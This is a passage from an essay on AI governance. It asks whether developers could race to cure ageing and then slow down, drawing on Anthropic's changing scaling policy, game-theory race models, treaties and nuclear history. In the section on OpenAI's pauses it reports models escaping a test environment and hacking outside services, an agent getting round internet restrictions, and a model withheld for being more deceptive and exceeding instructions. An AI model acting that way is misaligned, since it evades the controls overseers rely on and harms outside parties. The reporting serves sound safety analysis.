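The same kind of impatience could postpone superintelligence forever. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this. A launch would likewise bring its danger immediately and most of its benefits later, so people might decide "not today" each time the launch date arrived.

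He adds that this could happen even if nobody was inconsistent. The people with influence over a launch might always be neither very old nor very sick, and so have good reasons to wait a few decades. By then, a new group with its own reasons to wait would have replaced them.

How much this would matter depends on how people value the distant future. Suppose treatments have already cut mortality by 90%, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and yearly safety progress is 10%. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, waiting 32 years before launching gives the average person about 1,300 years of expected life, compared with 700 for launching immediately and 400 for never launching. With a 3% discount rate, though, never launching loses only about 1% of the value of the best plan. That loss rises to more than a third if superintelligence would also make life twice as good.

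Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, because somebody would eventually go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Competition strong enough to end an excessive delay would probably end a sensible one too, so a slowdown that can withstand competition needs some other way to end.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

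The closest real test of such a promise began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't introduce them in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The company defined the safeguards for the next levels of danger in detail but left later levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

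Many people took this as a firm commitment. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to abandon it. He set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, and the probability fell to about 0%.

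Anthropic's commitments were less binding than they looked. The original policy let the company relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception to let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, conclude that all the promises were conditional in principle.

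In May 2025, the month it first activated the stricter safeguards, Anthropic also amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which contained that amendment, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

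Anthropic removed the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, mainly because of competition. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise before it had to pause under it.

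Another reason was that nobody could tell for certain when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end. A trial of an anti-ageing treatment would take far longer, giving AI developers many more chances to argue that the evidence was out of date.

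Anthropic also found that it could not meet some of its later requirements alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to help by then, but they had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have made the missing safety levels easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

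Williams and Freund also report the argument that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a particular problem for the plan, because a company that had promised to stop once longevity was secured would have the same reason to find fault with every successful trial.

### What replaced the promise

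Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Some goals are quite specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters and compared it with a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic judged that it had met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is real progress, although the company set the goal and assessed the result itself.

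Two of Anthropic's promises to delay development survived, and both depend on its rivals. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if all its leading competitors can show strong safety measures that it can't yet match.

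Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but wrote that people had relied on its word and that future agreements between companies and governments would now be harder. He also pointed out that under its old exception, Anthropic might loosen its safeguards if somebody else reached a danger threshold first, but now it was willing to get there first itself. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considered unworkable, but should be held to account for having made the promise. Yudkowsky said he had never believed the promise.

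Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause attracts much more attention than publishing a worrying report and carrying on. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not have kept. Their view seems reasonable as a judgement of Anthropic, but it counts against the plan, which asks people to accept a great deal of risk in return for the same kind of promise.

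Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of changes). The newest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover.

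That version also changes which models could trigger a delay. A model can qualify if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation of AI research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. METR estimates that Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which would put the company close to this point. Even if it got there, its promise to delay as the leader would apply only if it had clear evidence that no rival was close behind.

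Anthropic has since shown that it can hold back without a binding promise. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and says it hopes "to formalize over time" what it has begun. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and it is too early to know whether this pause will qualify.

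Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer can propose further changes to its responsible scaling policy, and the board can approve them after consulting the trust. The policy was therefore never binding, because the people it was meant to restrain could change it. In one respect, though, it was harder to keep to than the later slowdown would be. Anthropic's main complaint was that its rivals had made no matching promise, and a slowdown that covered everyone would remove that complaint.

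### OpenAI stops for eleven days

OpenAI's experience shows that a leading developer can pause training when something goes wrong. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked several outside services, the company paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success, remained on hold after that. At about the same time, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

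Another incident followed on 20 September, when an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model responsible. The wider pause ended on 1 October.

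OpenAI then cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the decision and thought it left Anthropic in a strong commercial position. So OpenAI accepted some commercial disadvantage, although it hoped to use the same underlying model for later versions.

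These decisions are better evidence of willingness to stop than any written promise. But the September pause had a visible cause that engineers could fix in days. A slow phase might last decades, with no recent accident to justify it and no known way to pass the test for ending it. Stopping would be hardest to defend if the race had gone well, because the developers could point to the cures and a record without catastrophe.

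OpenAI could also have ended the pause whenever it wanted. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before each stage of a model's development and a board committee that may oversee the decisions. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework* let the company's leaders reject its safety group's recommendations. OpenAI acknowledges that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks.

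### After the German bomb

The Manhattan Project shows that a race can continue after the reason for it disappears. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was nowhere near a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, learned late that year that the Germans had given up, and he left on Christmas Eve. The others carried on and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

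Rotblat described his colleagues' reasons in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). Many were curious whether their calculations were right and wanted to postpone the argument about using the bomb until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. He was writing forty years later and may have misremembered conversations, but the dates alone show that the project continued after the fear that had started it was gone.

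The people in charge changed too. Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Harry Truman, who had known almost nothing about the bomb, had to decide whether to use it. By then the government had spent nearly $2 billion. James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy, had warned Roosevelt in March that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project produced nothing. An AI company that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars would face similar pressure from investors.

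The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in important ways. Nobody had promised to stop building the bomb if Germany dropped out. The war with Japan gave the government a new reason to continue, whereas a cure for ageing would give people a new reason to stop, because they would have far more to lose. The bomb's makers expected it to kill their enemies, while an AI catastrophe would kill the developers and their families too. The history is a reason not to rely on people to stop once their original motive is gone, but it can't show how well a law or formal agreement would have worked.

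### Who could undo the promise

A commitment device is only as strong as the difficulty of undoing it for whoever most wants to continue. The main candidates differ widely in this respect:

| Device | Who could undo it | Main weakness in a long slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's leaders and board | The people who want to continue can rewrite it |
| Contract | Everyone who signed it, acting together | All the parties may profit from continuing |
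| Law with a trigger | A later legislature | Officials may refuse to declare that the trigger has been met |
| Outside evaluators with access | The company, unless a law guarantees access | They can report a violation but not stop it |
| Limits on computing power | Whoever controls the chips and data centres | Better algorithms need fewer chips |
| Treaty | Any member that withdraws | A member may leave when continuing looks most valuable |

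A contract would bind a company only if somebody who wanted the slowdown had the right to enforce it. Investors are a poor choice, because they would share the gains from breaking it. The penalty would also have to be enormous, because a company that expected to earn an extra $500 billion by continuing would forfeit a $50 billion deposit. But English and American courts often refuse to enforce penalties far larger than the loss they are meant to cover.

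A law is harder to undo than a company policy, which the company's board can change in one meeting. Repealing an American law usually takes both houses of Congress and the president. The Trump administration was able to remove Joe Biden's safety-review rules without Congress because Biden had made them by executive order. Lawmakers could pass a law years in advance and have it take effect when an independent board certifies that a treatment has passed the agreed test. They would need to protect that board from dismissal, or a government that wanted to keep developing AI quickly could replace its members before they certified a treatment.

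Evaluators make the other devices more reliable because they make it harder to break a promise secretly. They need to see the models a company uses internally as well as the ones it sells, since a company could otherwise announce a slowdown and keep building. Anthropic's current policy requires that reviewers' organisations have no financial interest in the company. That rule is sensible for any slow phase, but a company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

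Physical limits on computing power would be hard for a new leader to reverse quickly. Governments could allow only a small number of registered data centres to train powerful AI, or have unneeded chips dismantled. But these limits would become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, a tenfold cut in computing power would delay progress by only about two years. Governments would have to keep tightening the limits or restrict research on algorithms too. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively when it ends, which could be more dangerous than steady progress.

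A treaty comes closest to providing the outside enforcer that Elster found missing from a single society, because other countries can punish one that breaks it. But a country may still be able to leave when the limits matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear weapons, lets a member leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Three months could be long enough to train a dangerous model if the data centres already existed, so a treaty would work better if it were backed by limits on computing power.

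The ways of making a slowdown binding that are hardest to undo are also the most likely to cause endless delay. Bostrom observes that when the leading company pauses alone, the pause ends automatically once a rival catches up. A government can keep a pause going longer than it should, particularly if public hostility to AI brought it to power. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere. He also fears that the institutions needed to enforce such a ban might lead towards a totalitarian world government.

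### What has to be ready before the race ends

Governments would have to set up most of this during the race phase, while the companies still needed permission, money or public support. Anthropic's experience shows the risk of leaving the hard parts until later. It postponed defining its strictest safeguards, and when they would soon be needed, it concluded that it might not be able to achieve them alone.

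Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, draws a different lesson from the same history. He argues that nobody knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely so far in advance. He has a point about technical details, since a list of safeguards written in 2023 would be a poor guide to AI in 2035. But lawmakers don't need to know much about future AI to settle who decides, what happens if nobody acts, and how the slowdown ends. They could let technical experts update the safeguards, but require approval from outside the industry for any change that weakened them.

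What happens if nobody acts may matter most. If a slowdown begins only when an official orders it, a company can put it off by delaying the order. If every licence to train powerful AI instead expired on the day a treatment passed the test, or on the final date if none had, people who wanted to continue would have to persuade a legislature to vote for it openly. The evaluators would need access before that day, and governments would need a list of the large data centres and a proven way to shut down training in them.

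They could also rehearse the slowdown with a compulsory two-week pause every year. This would show whether evaluators could confirm that training had stopped, whether companies could stop without harming customers, and who tried to cheat. Discovering these problems in a rehearsal would do far less harm than discovering them when the slow phase was due to begin.

The law would also need a way to end the slowdown. It could set the highest acceptable risk for a launch and require independent estimates of that risk every two or three years, with a public vote on whether to continue the slowdown. The body that made the decision could reserve seats for people who were old, seriously ill or still waiting for treatment, to guard against his scenario in which healthy people always find a reason to wait.

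## Getting rivals to slow down at the same time

A licensing law can stop only the companies it covers. If American developers stopped on the day a treatment passed its test and Chinese developers carried on, much of the danger would remain and the Americans would lose their lead. The plan therefore needs rivals who want to stop for their own reasons, or a joint limit that lets each side check the other's compliance.

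### A race that favours the careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.3.

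Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it wins. The gain and the cost balance when

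s = μ/(e × n)

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. They cut more corners when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They also do so when μ is low, because skill then matters less than willingness to take risks.

The table uses the model's formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, a team with no ability that took no precautions would tie with the most able team possible if that team took every precaution.

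| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a narrow lead produces a dangerous launch. More teams also mean more danger in most cases. (The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own ability. The winner of a large field is then unlikely to be a weak team that cut corners.)

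In this model, a cure for ageing would affect enmity, which measures how bad losing the race is compared with dying in a disaster. Suppose a rival's victory would be as bad for people as losing 20 good years of life. If they have 40 years left, enmity is 0.5. If treatments give them 1,400 years and the loss is still 20, enmity falls to about 0.014. With two teams whose capabilities are public, the risk of disaster then drops from 42% to about 1.4%. This is the best case for the plan, since the rivals become careful without signing an agreement.

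### Rivals who can respond

Teams in that model choose once, but real companies watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, but only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

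Whether the firms race depends on how high that risk is. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 65% and lowers its rival's by about 26%. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of AI's maximum speed, and that the yearly risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the firms can't sustain a slow pace if the yearly risk is below about 10%. If it is above about 25%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between those figures, the firms could end up either racing or keeping a slow pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

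Firms in the model slow down only at these very high risks, but they care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. The people who own and run real companies would lose their own lives in a catastrophe, and a cure would give them more to lose. A cure might also make them more patient. In the model, patience favours pacing if the risk keeps growing as AI pulls further ahead, because the worst danger then comes late in the race. If the risk is constant, patience makes no difference.

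The firms can keep each other at a slow pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. That threat is weaker if a firm can build a stronger model in secret. With the same illustrative figures, a yearly risk of 15% and a discount rate of 30%, the firms stay slow only if each learns of the other's progress within about 22 months. If the yearly risk is 11%, each has to find out within four months.

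Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes a slowdown harder. Both can be right, because the teams in Armstrong's model have no agreement to protect. This causes trouble for the plan when it switches from racing to slowing down. Secrecy may reduce the pressure to cut corners during the race, but once the slowdown begins, companies that have spent years hiding their best models would have to show them to their rivals, or to evaluators their rivals trust.

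### How a cure changes the choice

A made-up example with two countries shows why longer lives could end a race, and what could prevent that. Each country can race or slow down. Racing adds two percentage points to the risk that everyone dies, and it brings the racer an advantage worth five years of life per person, at the other country's expense. If both race, the advantages cancel out but the risks add up. The table gives the result for one country, in years of life per person:

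| Choices | 40 years at stake | 1,400 years at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival slows down | +4.2 | −23 |
| It slows down, its rival races | −5.8 | −33 |
| Both race | −1.6 | −56 |

A two-percentage-point risk shortens life expectancy by only 0.8 years when people have 40 years left, so racing is better for each country whatever its rival does. Both countries race, and both end up worse off than if they had both slowed down. If people have 1,400 years left, the same risk takes away 28 years, which makes slowing down better whatever the rival does. The better choice switches from racing to slowing down once people have more than 250 years left.

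After that point, nobody would need a treaty. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anyone wants to. She also lists valuable technologies that countries have held back for safety or ethical reasons. Her most useful examples here are human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which countries barely pursue, without explicit coordination, even though the technology could make them more competitive. However, a country that modified its children's genes would wait decades for any advantage, whereas better AI could bring one within months.

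Valuing future years less than present ones is enough to reverse the result. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years count as about 33 present years. The expected loss from racing is then only about 0.7 present years, so an advantage worth five present years would again justify the risk.

#### A rival without the treatment

The result also assumes that both countries have the treatment. If only one does, its rival still has 40 years at stake and keeps racing. The treated country does better by slowing down alone (−33) than by racing too (−56), so it slows down and its rival overtakes it.

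Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this kind of outcome "subversion". In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. They measure the harm of losing control relative to the benefit of a safe victory, and count a safe defeat as zero if the winner takes everything.

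Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states behaved alike, and both have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence takes. In the model, the leader will pause, even alone, once losing control is about as bad as winning is good. The trailing state keeps racing until losing control is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. If the two are evenly matched and losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, they could both pause or both race, depending on how much they trust each other.

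The country leading in AI will probably find the cures first, so the country behind will likely still be waiting for treatment. In the two-country example, the trailing country's racing shortens each treated person's life expectancy by 28 years through the added risk alone. Giving that country the treatment as a form of arms control would be a small expense compared with that loss, even if the factories and clinics cost a great deal.

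#### A rival who doubts the danger

A treated rival will also race if it thinks the risk is small. If it has 1,400 years at stake and values the advantage from racing at five years, it has reason to slow down only if it believes racing adds at least 0.36 percentage points to the risk. If it believes racing adds only 0.2 points, it expects to lose 2.8 years and gain five.

Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on how dangerous they believe AI to be. They argue that fear of AI has been rising, citing expert statements, new government institutes and a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This evidence supports slowing down now, but it is weak evidence of what governments would believe at the switch point. By then the world would have raced for a decade or more and received a cure, and a government that had always doubted the danger would feel vindicated.

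#### Fear of lasting domination

Longer lives could also make defeat worse. Suppose a country that lost the race would live under its rival's control permanently, making every year of life a tenth less valuable, and that racing lowers the chance of this by 20 percentage points. People then gain 2% of the value of their remaining lives by racing, and lose the same amount from its two-point risk. The gain and the loss are each 0.8 years if people have 40 years left and 28 years if they have 1,400, so life expectancy doesn't affect the decision. If people feared domination any more than this, they would race however long they expected to live.

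Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches an even bleaker result. In his model, the second country to deploy AGI gets almost nothing, and a disaster harms both countries equally whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when a country compares deploying first with waiting. Making the disaster worse deters neither country and only widens the range of conditions in which both rush into a launch with a negative expected value. Smaller accidents don't deter them either, because the benefit of deploying first is unchanged.

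The cancellation depends on the assumption that waiting gives no protection, because the rival will soon launch at the same risk anyway. In the two-country example, a country that stops does lower the risk. Tan's assumption seems most plausible in the last months before superintelligence, and less so while a slower pace still gives safety researchers time to catch up. He contrasts his result with a RAND model in which rivals can agree to be careful if the feared disaster outweighs the advantage of coming first. The RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, so a plan to race first and slow down later leads instead to the harder situation Tan models, in which the race is already under way.

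Tan suggests making developers pay for unsafe deployment, or sharing the winner's prize to make coming second less terrible. Liability can work only as a deterrent, because nobody would be left to collect damages after an extinction. Sharing the prize looks more promising between countries. The prize may also be smaller than Tan assumes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning would bring complete domination of the losers. If it wouldn't, the prospect of a long life is again a reason for caution, but only for a government that accepts their argument.

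### Pausing alone, by law or by treaty

A slowdown can begin with one developer, one government or several countries together, and Bostrom favors the first most. A leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions while staying ahead. This needs no new regulator, and if the danger is clear, a rival that catches up may also agree to stop. But he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead, far less than the 32-year wait after a cure that his simplest assumptions support when the starting risk is 50%.

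A national moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom sees more ways for it to go wrong. Officials might create rules that add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the serious risks. Developers might move abroad or work in secret. An exemption for national security would push AI from companies into the armed forces, where he expects more destructive uses and less democratic oversight, and could help a government turn AI against its own citizens and seize power. He thinks letting developers proceed once they meet a safety standard might be better in theory, but doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

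An international ban with inspections could close the military loophole, but, as described earlier, it might become permanent or need an oppressive system to enforce it. Countries might also cheat, or accuse each other of cheating until the dispute becomes a conflict. If enforcement is weak, development continues in the countries least willing to cooperate.

Bostrom suggests a more limited deal for use if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous AI is close. Both sides would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would suit an emergency in which researchers needed a few more months. A 32-year slow phase would need 63 renewals of a six-month deal, and either side could refuse any of them.

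Bad timing can also discredit a pause. Bostrom warns that people who consider one pause pointless will be less willing to accept another. People who give warnings also look foolish if they are ignored and no catastrophe follows. Racing first avoids a pointless early pause but makes the second problem worse, because the people calling for the slow phase would be the same ones who had warned about the race.

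### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,386 signatories by Fudenberg and Koh's count. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The plan would need much the same preparation during its race phase.

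The US government restricted a release by OpenAI and had earlier made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. It had few published rules for these decisions. These interventions show that the government can hold back American products quickly, but not that it can slow research, or any work in China.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI, and the United States to seek coordination with China. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He said he had changed his mind since people first proposed a pause in 2023 because today's models are "an almost endless gold mine" for learning about dangerous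 AI, while the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much.

He was less conciliatory toward China. The Indian Express reports that he opposed slowing American companies while Chinese ones were free to advance. He wanted stricter export controls on advanced chips and more protection against the theft and copying of American models. He argued that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, both countries would have more room to negotiate limits. They could start with a ban on AI help for biological weapons and compulsory testing before release, and perhaps later agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He thought a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as calling it "a key part of pacing" to keep the democracies'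 lead as large as possible.

According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, leaders of other companies expressed support, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

Governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. This reaction is predictable when a proposal asks both sides to slow down together while one side tries to increase its lead.

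Some Americans were suspicious for a similar reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown could protect its lead whether or not Amodei is sincere. The companies that found the cures would face the same suspicion if they then asked everyone else to stop.

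Washington later moved partway towards Amodei's proposals. His November essay welcomes two steps. The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated that the whole industry take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. The second is a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced around a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis and gives officials some practice in sharing bad news, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

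Amodei also announced in November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and its rivals are not delayed. At that rate, one company would have to delay pretraining for about 17 years to postpone those capabilities by one year. The extrapolation is crude, but it shows how little a leading company can do alone when others are close behind.

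Amodei hopes that good behaviour will also spread by example. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This may work for a practice that requires little sacrifice. A long slowdown would require far more, and a rival that lost a few recruits by refusing to join could still gain the lead. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to the front, although it could set the same good example from second place.

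Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses starting with domestic regulation, although in the group's scenario the international deal comes first.

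They would use an early pause to win an agreement, which nearly reverses the plan's order. Amodei would build a larger lead first and then bargain from strength. His approach fits the race phase better, but Beijing's response suggests that it may make negotiations harder.

### The Baruch Plan

With the atomic bomb, the United States also raced first and sought joint limits afterwards. It won the race in 1945, and on 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan for limits to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and would have wide powers of inspection. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

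Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before working out how to enforce the ban. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and it did not want foreign inspectors travelling through a closed country on behalf of an authority that the Americans and their allies would probably dominate. Under Baruch's terms, it would have had to expose its nuclear work and halt its bomb project while the Americans still had the weapons and the knowledge to make more. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations.

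The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Better terms might have failed too, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb, and he may never have intended to stop. Still, Baruch gave him an easy reason to refuse by asking the Soviet Union, which was behind, to accept the limits before the United States did.

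A country that won the race to cure ageing and then called for a slowdown would be in Baruch's position. It would have the best AI, and a freeze would preserve its lead. Even if it asked for the freeze for everyone's safety, its rival could see the request as a way to keep it in second place forever.

The winner could offer its rivals more than Baruch could. He could promise help with peaceful nuclear energy, which was years from producing useful power. A treatment for ageing would be valuable immediately, including to the elderly leaders who had to decide whether to sign. Stalin could expect a Soviet bomb to protect him from an American one, but a second dangerous AI would protect nobody from the first if its makers couldn't control it either. This would give rivals a reason to slow down together only if both governments believed it.

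Inspectors could verify a halt to the biggest training runs with some confidence, because the largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city and are difficult to hide. Smaller experiments might escape them, and a better algorithm is easy to conceal because it fits on a memory stick.

The most useful difference from 1946 is that American and Chinese leaders don't know whose laboratories will find a cure for ageing, so each side has some reason to want fair terms for the loser. By June 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union both knew that only the United States had the bomb. American and Chinese leaders could agree during the race phase that whoever found a treatment would share it, and that both countries would stop on the same day under the same inspections. Those terms become less attractive to either side as it pulls further ahead.

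## Comparing the plan with other routes to longer lives

Racing for the cures and slowing down afterwards is only one way to pursue longer lives. People could also stop AI development earlier, fund ageing research without waiting for better AI, or try to preserve the dying until medicine can help them.

Suppose that AGI already exists, that launching superintelligence today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that a successful launch would end ageing at once. About 0.75% of people die of other causes each year. If only superintelligence can cure ageing, the plan means launching now, which gives everyone alive a 50% chance of living to receive the cures.

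### Pausing once AGI exists

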